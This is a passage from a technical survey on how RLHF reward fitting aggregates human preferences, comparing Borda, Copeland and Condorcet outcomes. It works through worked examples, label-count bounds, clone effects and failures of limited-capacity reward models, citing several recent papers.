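| US elections | 538 | 99.6 per cent |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100 per cent |

The internet polls most resemble preference training, in which a few people judge many candidates. Polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 9 options and 33 ballots. The number of voters seems to explain much of the difference between these polls and the elections. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, as reporting that 83 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes had a winner, as did 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300.

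Some elections lack a strict Condorcet winner only because of ties. In the datasets of *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 per cent of elections had a strict Condorcet winner. Another 8 per cent had a candidate that tied with at least one rival and lost to none, which leaves about 6 per cent in which every candidate lost to another. The share with a strict winner was about 96 per cent in datasets where voters nearly agreed, but 37 per cent in rankings of cities.

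Condorcet winners were less common in an older tally. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Deemen, 2014) reviewed studies of 265 elections, 25 of which had no such winner, though researchers may have been more likely to write about elections where the paradox occurred.

When cycles occur at the top, they can depend on very few votes. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

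Preference datasets for language models rarely permit such a count, because it requires several people to compare every pair of answers to the same prompt. With 64 answers there are 2,016 pairs, so five annotators would have to give 10,080 judgements for a single prompt.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied cycles in pooled human preferences, using ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. They count a cycle only if each answer in it beats the next with at least a share ½ + δ of the votes, where δ is a margin chosen to exclude near-ties. They also point out that the number of cycles depends on how finely a reward model distinguishes answers. If the model treats two of the three answers in a cycle as identical, the comparisons it has to fit no longer contain that cycle.

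In their experiments, the loss from comparisons that no single score can fit generally grew as the model's representation became finer. This loss does not measure how often majority preferences form cycles, because it would also be positive for the five people choosing a colour, whose majorities form a consistent ranking but whose votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

### Selecting among 64 model answers

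In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) measure whether a majority-preferred answer exists among a language model's answers. Their methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and choose among its answers when a prompt arrives. The model writes 64 answers, and a preference model like the one in NLHF estimates the vote on every pair. These estimates form a table like the one for the five people, but with 64 rows.

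The researchers compare three ways of using the table:

- Best-of-Nash solves the NLHF game for these 64 answers and draws from the equilibrium distribution.
- Nash Mirror Descent approximates the same equilibrium by repeatedly raising the probability of answers that do well against the current mixture.
- Borda selection takes the answer with the highest Borda score.

They tested these methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (instruction following). Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each selected answer with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a draw when the two verdicts disagreed. The table gives the win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

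| | TLDR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Borda selection | 72.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |

Selection of any kind improved the answers by 10 to 25 percentage points, while Borda and Best-of-Nash differed by 1 to 3. Each dataset had 100 prompts, so changing one verdict from a loss to a win raises the win rate by one point. The small differences between the two rules are therefore weak evidence that either is better.

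The results are so close because Borda and Best-of-Nash usually return the same text. According to the tables, the answer with the highest Borda score was also the Condorcet winner in 73.8 per cent of the 64-answer samples, and the equilibrium puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner when there is one. At least 73.8 per cent of the samples therefore had a Condorcet winner. The share may be higher, because a Condorcet winner does not always have the highest Borda score. Under the coin-toss model, fewer than one in 10^17 samples of 64 answers would have a Condorcet winner. The 73.8 per cent figure does not measure how often there were cycles among lower-ranked answers.

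How far this carries over to people is uncertain, because no group of annotators voted on the 64 answers. A preference model may hide real disagreements and make the majorities look more orderly than they are. Its errors could also create cycles that people's votes would not contain. The check counts a lead of 50.1 to 49.9 as a majority, although estimation errors could easily reverse it. A model also judges the final comparison, and model judges can produce cycles of their own.

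A winner among 64 sampled answers may also lose to an answer outside the sample. Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound on how badly such an answer can beat their selection, but the bound requires a sample larger than the number of possible answers. It could apply if the possible answers were a short list of colours. Free text has far more possible answers than anyone could sample, so the measured win rates are the only useful evidence there.

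In a separate test on HelpSteer2, the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The answer that the reward model scored highest out of 128 won 64 per cent of contests against the answer that people had preferred, and Best-of-Nash won 68 per cent. The voting rule may not account for all of the four-point gain, because the two methods also used different estimates of what people prefer. When Borda and Best-of-Nash used the same preference model on HelpSteer2, the gap was less than one point, which suggests that much of the gain came from the pairwise estimates.

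Hosseini and colleagues also compared selection with training. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on HelpSteer2 with Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' training algorithm for NLHF. Its win rate rose from 34.2 to about 41 per cent (the paper gives both 40.5 and 41.5). Selecting among 64 answers from the untrained model did better, at 50.5 per cent for Best-of-Nash and 52 per cent for Nash Mirror Descent. Training mainly turned losses into draws, since outright wins rose only from 13 to 14 per cent, compared with 29 and 33 per cent for the two selection methods. All three methods used the same preference model and aimed at the same kind of equilibrium, so the results compare a single short training run with a search that generates 64 answers for every prompt, and are not evidence against NLHF as a voting rule.

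### When the voting rule changes the answer

Borda and Condorcet-consistent rules pick the same answer whenever the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score. This is certain in a population that fits the Bradley-Terry model. In other populations it is certain only if the winner's majorities are very large. Suppose there are n answers and the Condorcet winner gets at least a share s of the votes against each rival. Its Borda score is then at least s. A rival gets at most 1 − s against the winner and at most every vote against the other n − 2 answers, so its Borda score is at most (n − 1 − s)/(n − 1). The winner is sure to lead if

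s > (n − 1)/n.

With three answers the threshold is two thirds, so blue's 60 per cent falls short. With 64 answers the threshold is 98.4 per cent, which few answers will reach on any prompt where people disagree. The frequent agreement that Hosseini and colleagues found was therefore due to their data, and no theorem guarantees it for long lists.

The rules pick different winners when the Condorcet winner's majorities are narrow and a rival does much better against the rest of the list, as red does against green. For a language model, the risk is greatest on a contested question where the sample also contains many poor answers, because the two sides may differ on whether the poor answers are better than their opponents' favourite. Where people share a standard of quality, as they often do for summaries, a good answer tends to win both its individual contests and the Borda count, so the choice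 of rule matters little.

When there is no Condorcet winner, Condorcet consistency gives no basis for choosing between rules, and the rules can return different kinds of output. Borda selection still returns one answer unless scores tie, whereas NLHF without a penalty returns a mixture of several. Rules that return a single winner may still agree with one another. Todd and Volić compared minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, three established rules that differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. Apart from ties, all three chose the same candidate in each of the 16 US and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić's own rule, which ranks candidates by a random walk from losers to the candidates who beat them, matched that choice in only six of the 16.

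## Fitting a reward: pooled votes, single labels and majority labels

The scores in a fitted reward model depend on how many people label each pair of answers. If many people label each pair, the scores rank answers by Borda count, so a Condorcet winner can lose. If each pair has only one label, the scores rank answers by Copeland score, and an answer that wins all its labelled contests comes first. Both results assume that every answer has its own adjustable score, which is only partly true of a real network.

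### Why pooled votes produce a Borda ranking

Take one prompt, and suppose the developer repeatedly draws two answers independently from a distribution D and asks a randomly chosen person which is better. Suppose also that there are enough labels to reveal the true vote on every pair. Maximising the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood then means choosing the scores r that minimise

L(r) = −Σ D(y) · D(z) · P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

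where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of answers y and z. The Borda score of y is its average share of the votes against an answer drawn from D:

B(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y over z), summed over z,

where a contest between an answer and itself counts as half a vote. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores put the answers in order of B(y). The proof has three steps.

1. Differentiate L with respect to the score of one answer, y. The result is D(y) · Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]. The bracket is the share of votes that the scores predict for y against z, minus the share that y actually gets.
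2. At a minimum this derivative is zero, so the prediction errors for y average out to zero. Rearranging gives B(y) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).
3. Write f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every answer, and the equation in step 2 becomes B(y) = f(r(y)). Since σ always increases, f does too. One answer therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

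The equation in step 2 is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and several later authors rediscovered it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) brought the result to RLHF. It describes differences between annotators as hidden context, information that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. To address this, it proposes estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, which can show a developer where annotators disagree.

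Some developers add a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², to the loss. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the equation then becomes B(y) = λ · r(y) + f(r(y)), and that the right-hand side still increases with the score, so the ranking stays the same.

Without that penalty, the proof requires a set of finite scores that minimises the loss. Holliday and colleagues use a condition from 1957 that guarantees one. If we draw an arrow from x to y whenever at least one person prefers x to y, the condition is that every answer can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Of the 1,399 preference profiles in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of human judgements, 1,320 meet the condition. The five people's votes on red, green and blue also meet it. Nobody prefers green to red, but the arrows still lead from green to red through blue, because two people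 prefer green to blue and three prefer blue to red.

### The fit for red, green and blue

Suppose the developer samples the three colours equally often. Only differences between scores matter, so we can fix green's score at 0. Write R and B for the scores of red and blue. Leaving out each colour's contest with itself, step 2 gives

σ(R − B) + σ(R) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4,

σ(B − R) + σ(B) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

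The solution is R ≈ 1.55 and B ≈ 1.24. The table compares the votes with the shares that these scores predict.

| Contest | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 18 points. The errors cancel for each colour, as step 2 requires. For example, the fit gives red too many votes against blue and too few against green. It also predicts the wrong winner between red and blue.

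We can see why by starting the fit with red and blue at the same score s. The votes between them pull blue up by 0.1 and red down by 0.1. The votes against green pull red up by 1 − σ(s) and blue up by 0.6 − σ(s), which is 0.4 less. The net upward pull on red is 0.2 stronger, so red moves ahead. In this fit, red's unanimous win over green counts as evidence that red is better than blue.

DPO has the same optimum. If the reference policy is uniform, so that it gives each colour one third of the time, the trained policy's probabilities are proportional to e^(r(y)/β). With β = 1 it answers red 51 per cent of the time, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent. With β = 0.1 it answers red about 95 per cent of the time and blue almost all of the rest, although 60 per cent of people prefer blue to red. No value of β puts blue ahead, because β changes how far apart the probabilities are and not their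 order. (A reference policy that already favoured blue could keep it in front.)

The fitted scores can also differ from the average strength of people's preferences. Procaccia and colleagues compare two populations choosing between answers a and b. In the first, everyone scores b about 0.69 points above a. In the second, half the people score b 6.91 points above a, and the rest score it 0.69 points below. If each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, a gets one third of the votes in both populations, so the fit gives b a lead of 0.69 in both, even though the average lead in the second is 3.11. They prove that the error can be arbitrarily large for any method of learning from such votes.

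### The winner depends on what the developer samples

The Borda score averages over the answers in D, so changing D can change the winner even if nobody's opinion changes. Let g be green's share of the sampled answers. Blue gets 0.1 more of the vote than red when the opponent is red or blue, and 0.4 less when the opponent is green. Hence

B(red) − B(blue) = 0.4g − 0.1(1 − g) = 0.5g − 0.1.

Red has the higher score only if g is above 20 per cent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare lists with and without green, and the formula also covers the shares in between. If a developer filters out weak answers before annotation and this cuts green from a third of the sample to a tenth, blue wins instead.

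Successive rounds of training can have the same effect. After one round with β = 1, the policy answers green 11 per cent of the time. If the developer samples new comparisons from that policy and fits a new reward model only to them, blue scores higher than red. Sampling from the improved policy removes some of the poor answers that gave red its advantage. This is not guaranteed to work for other profiles, and it does not resolve a cycle.

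The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. The Borda theorem requires the two answers in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution, and developers do not always choose pairs that way. Suppose the developer compares red with green and blue with green equally often, but compares red with blue w times as often. Red and blue tie at w = 2, and blue ranks first when w is larger.

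The mix of comparisons affects the ranking only when no set of scores can reproduce all the vote shares. If the population fitted the Bradley-Terry model, the true scores would predict every vote share exactly, and fitting would recover them whatever the mix.

### Near-duplicate answers

Different wordings of the same answer enter the comparisons as separate candidates, which can also change the winner. Suppose the list contains "green", "blue" and four wordings of "red" that everyone considers equally good. If the developer samples all six equally often, green makes up only a sixth of the sample. Each wording of red then has fewer contests against green, which it wins easily, and more against other wordings of red, which it only ties, so blue wins. Blue would also win if it had four wordings and red had one.

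Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate cannot change the outcome. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward fitting by requiring that a new answer close enough to an existing one get nearly the same score and leave the other scores nearly unchanged. The standard fit fails this requirement even for exact copies. In their proof, a, b and c have total vote shares of 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41, counting half a vote for each answer against itself. After a copy of c is added, a has 2.04 and b has 2.14, so b takes the lead.

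The majorities in that example form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If c is copied, b beats one more opponent and a loses to one more.

Merging exact copies before training is simple, but near-copies are harder to define. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and the weight w(y) is the share of the space closer to y than to any other candidate. The loss multiplies the term for each pair of answers y and z by w(y) · w(z), and the weights also apply to the penalty on large scores. Together, the near-copies in a cluster then have roughly the weight that a single answer would have had.

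For example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The last answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, so their combined weight is 0.42, up from 0.375 for the original alone. The closer the copy is to the original, the smaller the change in the total.

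Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-copies if people's preferences change smoothly across the space. They also show that it ranks answers by Σ w(z) · P(y over z), which is a Borda score with w in place of the sampling distribution D. The method therefore stabilises the Borda ranking but does not make it Condorcet-consistent. If each colour has a third of the total weight, red wins regardless of how many wordings each colour has.

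The guarantee also depends on the measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer must now decide when two answers count as close, instead of detecting duplicates. That can be difficult because adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but can reverse people's opinion of it.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained small networks on the comparisons, with and without additional near-copies. The near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same under the weighted fit. The test shows that the problem can occur with real text, but it doesn't show how common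 the problem is, because the researchers built the dataset to produce it.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that this criticism of RLHF doesn't reflect how developers collect data. Labels are expensive, so usually only one person compares each pair of answers. They therefore assume that every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, though different people may label different pairs.

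The Borda theorem then implies that the fit ranks answers by Copeland score, the number of contests each one wins, because every vote share in the data is 0 or 1. If one of n answers wins all its labelled contests, it has n − 1 wins and every other answer has at most n − 2, so it gets the highest fitted score. If the labels contain no cycle, the numbers of wins are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, and the fit reproduces the whole ranking. Reward fitting is therefore Condorcet-consistent and pairwise majority consistent with respect to the labels.

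Xiao and colleagues extend the result to data with several labels per pair. In their method, Copeland RLHF, the developer replaces the labels on each pair with one label for the majority's choice and then fits the scores as usual. On complete rankings, the method also satisfies Pareto optimality, because if everyone prefers one answer to another, the first beats the second and everything the second beats, so it has at least one more win. For the five people, the majority labels give blue two wins, red one and green none, so blue comes first.

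Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already reduce votes to majority labels before fitting, because they regard the split as noise. This removes the margins that made red win, so red's 5 to 0 victory over green counts the same as blue's 3 to 2 victory over red. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the size of a majority should matter, and Borda and Condorcet disagree about that.

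Majority labels also protect a Condorcet winner from near-copies of its rivals, since the winner beats the copies too. They give no such protection in a cycle. In the example with a, b and c, each answer starts with one win. Adding the copy of c gives b a second win while a still has one, so b takes the lead under the Copeland count as well.

### What a single label reveals about the population

Xiao and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite its failures on pooled votes. The explanation is weaker than it looks, because the theorem concerns the labels the developer samples, and a Condorcet winner among those labels may not be one in the population.

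Suppose the developer independently draws one label for each pair of colours. Blue wins both its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Red always beats green, so it wins both its contests whenever it is labelled the winner against blue, which has probability 0.4. The remaining 24 per cent of draws form the cycle described earlier, and all three colours get the same score. Red is therefore more likely than blue to be the labelled winner, even though a majority of the population prefers blue to red.

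Taking the majority of several labels per pair improves matters slowly. The table gives rounded probabilities.

| Labels per pair | Blue wins | Red wins | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 11 | 57% | 25% | 19% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

Single labels also favour red on average. The expected number of wins is 1.4 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green, which are the Borda totals of 7, 6 and 2 divided by the number of people. In general, an answer's expected number of wins under single labels is the sum of its vote shares against the others, so a Copeland count based on single labels is a noisy Borda count.

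The figures change if one person labels all three pairs, as happened with InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked all the sampled answers to a prompt. The comparisons from one ranking contain no cycle, and the labelled winner is that contractor's favourite. If the labeller is chosen at random from the five people, the winner is blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent, and the fitted scores for a single prompt reflect only that person's ranking. Where a dataset contains only two answers per prompt, the labelled winner is whichever answer the annotator picked. In both cases the labels satisfy Condorcet consistency, but they provide little evidence of what a majority prefers.

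### How many labels a majority needs

A simple bound shows how many labels are enough to find a Condorcet winner. Suppose the winner gets at least ½ + δ of the population's votes against each of its n − 1 rivals, and the developer collects k independent labels for each pair.

Against one rival, the labels fail to give the winner a majority only if its share of them is at least δ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of this to e^(−2kδ²). The chance of failing against at least one of the n − 1 rivals is at most the sum of the separate chances, (n − 1) · e^(−2kδ²). To keep this below a chosen error rate ε, it is enough that

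k ≥ ln((n − 1)/ε) / (2δ²).

For the five people, n = 3 and δ = 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the bound requires 185 labels per pair. This is conservative, since an exact calculation assuming independent pairs gives about 95. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, far fewer than either figure.

The bound on labels per pair depends much more on the size of the majority than on the number of answers. If blue won only 55 per cent of the votes against each rival, the bound would rise from 185 to 738. With 64 answers and 60 per cent majorities, it is 357. But 64 answers form 2,016 pairs, so labelling all of them would take about 720,000 labels for a single prompt. A developer could avoid many of these labels by dropping answers that are clearly losing. The dependence on 1/δ² would remain, because a narrow majority is hard to tell from a narrow minority.

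People can label at most a few prompts this thoroughly, so the argument from single labels does not explain why RLHF should find the majority's choice on close questions. The argument is more convincing where people nearly agree. If the winner gets 95 per cent of the votes against each of two rivals, one label per pair identifies it about 90 per cent of the time. But the winner also has the highest Borda score, so pooled votes would identify it too.

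### Pooling labels across similar prompts

A reward model fits all its prompts together, which also undermines the theorem about single labels. People ask for a colour in many different ways, and a model that has learned anything general gives "blue" a similar score each time.

Suppose the data contain N such prompts, with one label for each pair on each prompt, and the network gives each colour the same score throughout. The loss for a pair of colours y and z is then

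−[N(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + N(z over y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y))],

where N(y over z) is the number of prompts on which the label favours y. As N grows, N(y over z)/N approaches the population's vote share P(y over z). The network is therefore fitting pooled votes again, and red comes first.

To rank the responses to each prompt by that prompt's own Copeland scores, the network would have to score each prompt separately and reproduce every label, including the unrepresentative ones. The more it generalises, the closer its ranking comes to the Borda ranking. Real networks fall between these two cases, and their limited capacity causes further errors.

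In the experiment with descriptions of Paris, each description appeared in only one comparison, so no pair had a split vote. The networks still learned scores that varied by topic, and near-copies changed which topic scored highest. Near-copies could not have had this effect if each text had its own separate score, fitted only to that text's single comparison.

But pooling makes majority labels more useful. Let q be the probability that the majority of k labels favours blue over red, which is also the probability that it favours blue over green. If the developer takes a majority on each prompt, and the network then pools these labels across many similar prompts, blue wins a share q of its contests instead of 60 per cent. Blue's total is 2q and red's is 1 + (1 − q), so blue leads when q is above two thirds.

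With three labels per pair, q is 64.8 per cent and red still leads, but with five it is 68.3 per cent and blue leads. Five labels per pair are therefore enough if the developer has enough similar prompts, whereas a developer with only one prompt needs about 95. Taking the majority on each prompt enlarges blue's majority enough that the Borda count agrees with Condorcet's principle.

This works only if opinion splits the same way on all the pooled prompts. It also requires many labels when there are many answers to compare. With 64 answers, raising a 60 per cent majority to the 98.4 per cent that guarantees a Borda lead takes roughly 115 labels per pair on each prompt.

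### When the best scores are infinite

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to majority labels can also leave no finite scores that fit best. The majority labels for the five people favour blue over red, blue over green and red over green. If the scores rank blue above red and red above green, doubling them widens every gap and makes every label more probable under the model. Each further doubling improves the fit again.

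The same happens whenever the labels contain a Condorcet winner. No label favours another answer over the winner, so no arrow in the 1957 condition leads to it, and raising its score always improves the fit. Xiao and colleagues' proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which requires a finite minimum, but the loss has none in the cases that Condorcet consistency is about.

A small penalty on large scores repairs the proof. Adding (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss gives

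number of wins of y = λ · r(y) + Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over the other answers z.

Adding the constant σ(0) = ½ to both sides extends the sum to all the answers. The right-hand side is then the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so the fitted scores follow the Copeland ranking for any positive λ, but the gaps between them depend on λ. The table gives the result of fitting scores to the majority labels on the three colours and then training with β = 1 from a uniform reference policy.

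| Penalty λ | Blue's lead over red | How often the policy answers blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

In practice, training also stops after a limited number of passes through the data, which keeps the scores finite without an explicit penalty. The gaps between scores then depend on when training stops. With pooled votes, when the fit is finite, the size of the majorities determines the gaps instead, and β determines how strongly the policy responds to them.

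With majority labels, β no longer limits how far DPO moves the policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, continued training keeps raising that answer's probability, so Holliday and colleagues extend their version of the DPO rule to give it all the probability.

IPO, a variant of DPO, avoids the problem by replacing the logistic loss with a squared error, which gives each comparison a finite target instead of rewarding an ever larger gap. Holliday and colleagues show that on complete rankings, IPO's solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential function of its Borda score. With majority labels in place of the votes, the same formula uses the Copeland score, and the gaps between answers stay finite.

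## Reward and policy networks of limited capacity

The Borda and Copeland results assume that training can change one answer's score without affecting any other. A real reward model computes every score from one set of parameters, so it cannot produce some rankings. The ranking it learns can then violate even Pareto optimality, which Borda and Copeland rankings always satisfy. The policy network's limited capacity causes separate problems.

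### Scores from shared features

A reward model usually turns a prompt and an answer into a list of d numbers, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ · x(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y).

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) holds the features fixed and studies how the choice of loss determines the weights θ.

Limited capacity can help or hurt a Condorcet winner, depending on the features. Suppose a model has a single feature, equal to 0 for green, 1 for red and 2 for blue. A positive weight ranks blue over red over green, a negative weight reverses that order, and the other four rankings are impossible. Fitting the five people's pooled votes gives a weight of about 0.58, so the model returns the majority ranking, which free scores do not produce. But if the feature is 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for blue, the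 fitted weight is negative and blue, the Condorcet winner, comes last.

In the second case, the only ranking the model can represent with blue first also puts green above red, even though all five people prefer red to green. Condorcet consistency and Pareto optimality then conflict, although Copeland's rule satisfies both when scores are unconstrained. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, for each annotator, some θ reproduces that annotator's ranking.

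Even under that assumption, a broad class of losses, including the Bradley-Terry, exponential and hinge losses, provably fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The result holds even when every annotator ranks every answer, so it does not depend on missing or unbalanced data.

### A unanimous preference reversed

Their proof places three answers, a, b and c, in a plane and adds a near-copy of each. The table below gives one numerical instance. Seventy per cent of annotators weight the two features by (1, 3), and 30 per cent weight them by (−1, 0). (The published proof uses (1, 1) for the larger group, which does not produce the ranking it needs. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the proof contains a wrong value and that the theorem survives the correction.)

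| Answer | Features | Score for the 70% | Score for the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 1.15 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.09 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.61 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.56 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about (0.53, 0.08) and ranks c above c′. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking is the majority ranking and the weights (1, 3) would produce it.

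The groups disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs. In 12 of those, the answers are far apart, and the larger group mostly prefers the answer further to the right. Matching these 70/30 votes requires a moderate weight on the first feature and very little on the second. Ranking c′ above c would require a second weight more than twice the first, which would worsen the predictions for the other pairs. It would only slightly improve the prediction for c and c′, because they are so close together that any moderate weights give them nearly equal scores.

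Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a budget. The budget is the length of θ, which is limited because the loss penalizes large scores when annotators disagree. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between distant answers have the most influence on the direction of θ. If the length of θ is fixed, the same failure can occur with a single annotator. Suppose a is at (1, 0), b is at (0, 0), c is very slightly up and to the left of b, and the annotator's weights are (0.5, 1). The annotator prefers c to b, but a is far from both, so its comparisons with them pull θ towards (1, 0), which ranks b above c.

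The reversal in the table is small. A score gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of c over c′ by about 1.6 when β = 0.1. But everyone prefers c′ to c, so this shift is in the wrong direction, and it could not happen if the scores were free.

### Majority labels and a Copeland-based remedy

When a reward model can give each response any score, fitting it to majority labels satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues show that when scores must be linear in the features, fitting to majority labels still returns the majority ranking whenever the features can express it. However, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality in the linear case.

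The single feature with red at 0, green at 1 and blue at 2 shows why. The five people's majorities favour blue over red, red over green and blue over green. Since all five prefer red to green, a Pareto-optimal rule must return red, green, blue. Suppose instead that three people rank blue over red over green and two rank green over blue over red. The majority directions are the same, but everyone prefers blue to red, so the rule must return blue, green, red. A rule that uses only majority directions gives the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Ge and colleagues need a larger construction because they require the features to express each annotator's ranking.

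Their remedy is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the positions of the ranking one at a time:

1. List the answers in order of Copeland score.
2. For each one, check whether some θ can put it in the next position while keeping the positions already filled and every unanimous preference.
3. Place the first answer that passes, and move on to the next position.

The resulting rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if more than half of the annotators do, and raising the winning answer in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

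This rule is hard to use in training. Each check is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and 64 answers require up to 2,080 of them. The features must stay fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network by gradient descent. The rule also needs to know which preferences are unanimous and which answer wins each majority. With one label per pair, every labelled preference looks unanimous, including those that most people would reject. Nasipuri and colleagues add that the rule returns nothing if no θ respects all the unanimous preferences.

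One proposed alternative is a single linear program. It adds an adjustable correction to each answer's linear score and requires the corrected scores to follow the majorities, except any removed to break cycles. It minimises the total size of the corrections plus a penalty on comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. The penalty matters because a new answer has no correction, so a deployed model can use only the linear part.

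The researchers tested this on a sample of 500 questions. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each statement was represented by 768 features from a small text encoder. The linear part of the researchers' solution reversed 0.44 per cent of unanimous preferences and 1.72 per cent of other majority preferences. A linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.24 per cent and 22.71 per cent, respectively.

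If each statement had its own free score, the fitted scores would rank the statements by Borda count and reverse no unanimous preference. The 2.24 per cent therefore reflects the shared weights, or possibly an incomplete fit. Some of the 22.71 per cent may come from the Borda count. Both methods were tested on the same comparisons used to fit them, so the figures are little evidence of how they would perform on new statements.

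### Whether larger reward networks escape

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a more flexible reward function would remove the problem. (They treat written principles as the voters, but the mathematics is the same for people.) They prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The counterexample needs only two features and three annotators. It works as follows:

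1. Put two answers at the same point and find the free scores that best fit everyone's votes.
2. Arrange the other answers so that one simple function, −x₁ − x₂, gives exactly those scores, and no other polynomial of the chosen degree does.
3. Move one of the two coinciding answers slightly up and to the right, which every annotator considers an improvement. The fitted function changes very little, so it gives that answer a lower score.

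The construction uses 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For any fixed width of at least two, some bound on the parameters and some set of answers make the best-fitting network reverse a unanimous preference. For a network with 100 hidden units, the construction in the proof needs about 1.5 million answers.

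Each of these theorems concerns a fixed network and a dataset constructed to make it fail. A developer can instead enlarge the network until it fits the data. A large enough network can give every answer in a finite dataset its own score, so the Borda and Copeland results hold again for those answers. Nasipuri and colleagues show that d features can express any ranking of up to d + 1 answers, barring coincidences in the features. A model with a few thousand features can therefore rank 64 answers to one prompt in any order. But the same weights must work for every prompt, and the InstructGPT data contained at least 132,000 answers.

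Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deep networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The worst cases rule out a general guarantee for a network of fixed size, but they do not show that violations are common in large networks. Extra capacity also lets a network reproduce unrepresentative labels, and the free-score theorems do not cover answers outside the training data.

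Changing the comparisons can instead restore Pareto optimality. With linear scores, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality returns if these differences all have the same length and their directions are spread uniformly, provided that at least two annotators have different weights. The result also covers pairs that nobody compared.

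Under those conditions, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights. If θ gets a unanimous preference wrong, turning it towards the direction everyone prefers brings it closer to every annotator's weights and lowers the loss for all of them, so the original θ could not have been the best fit.

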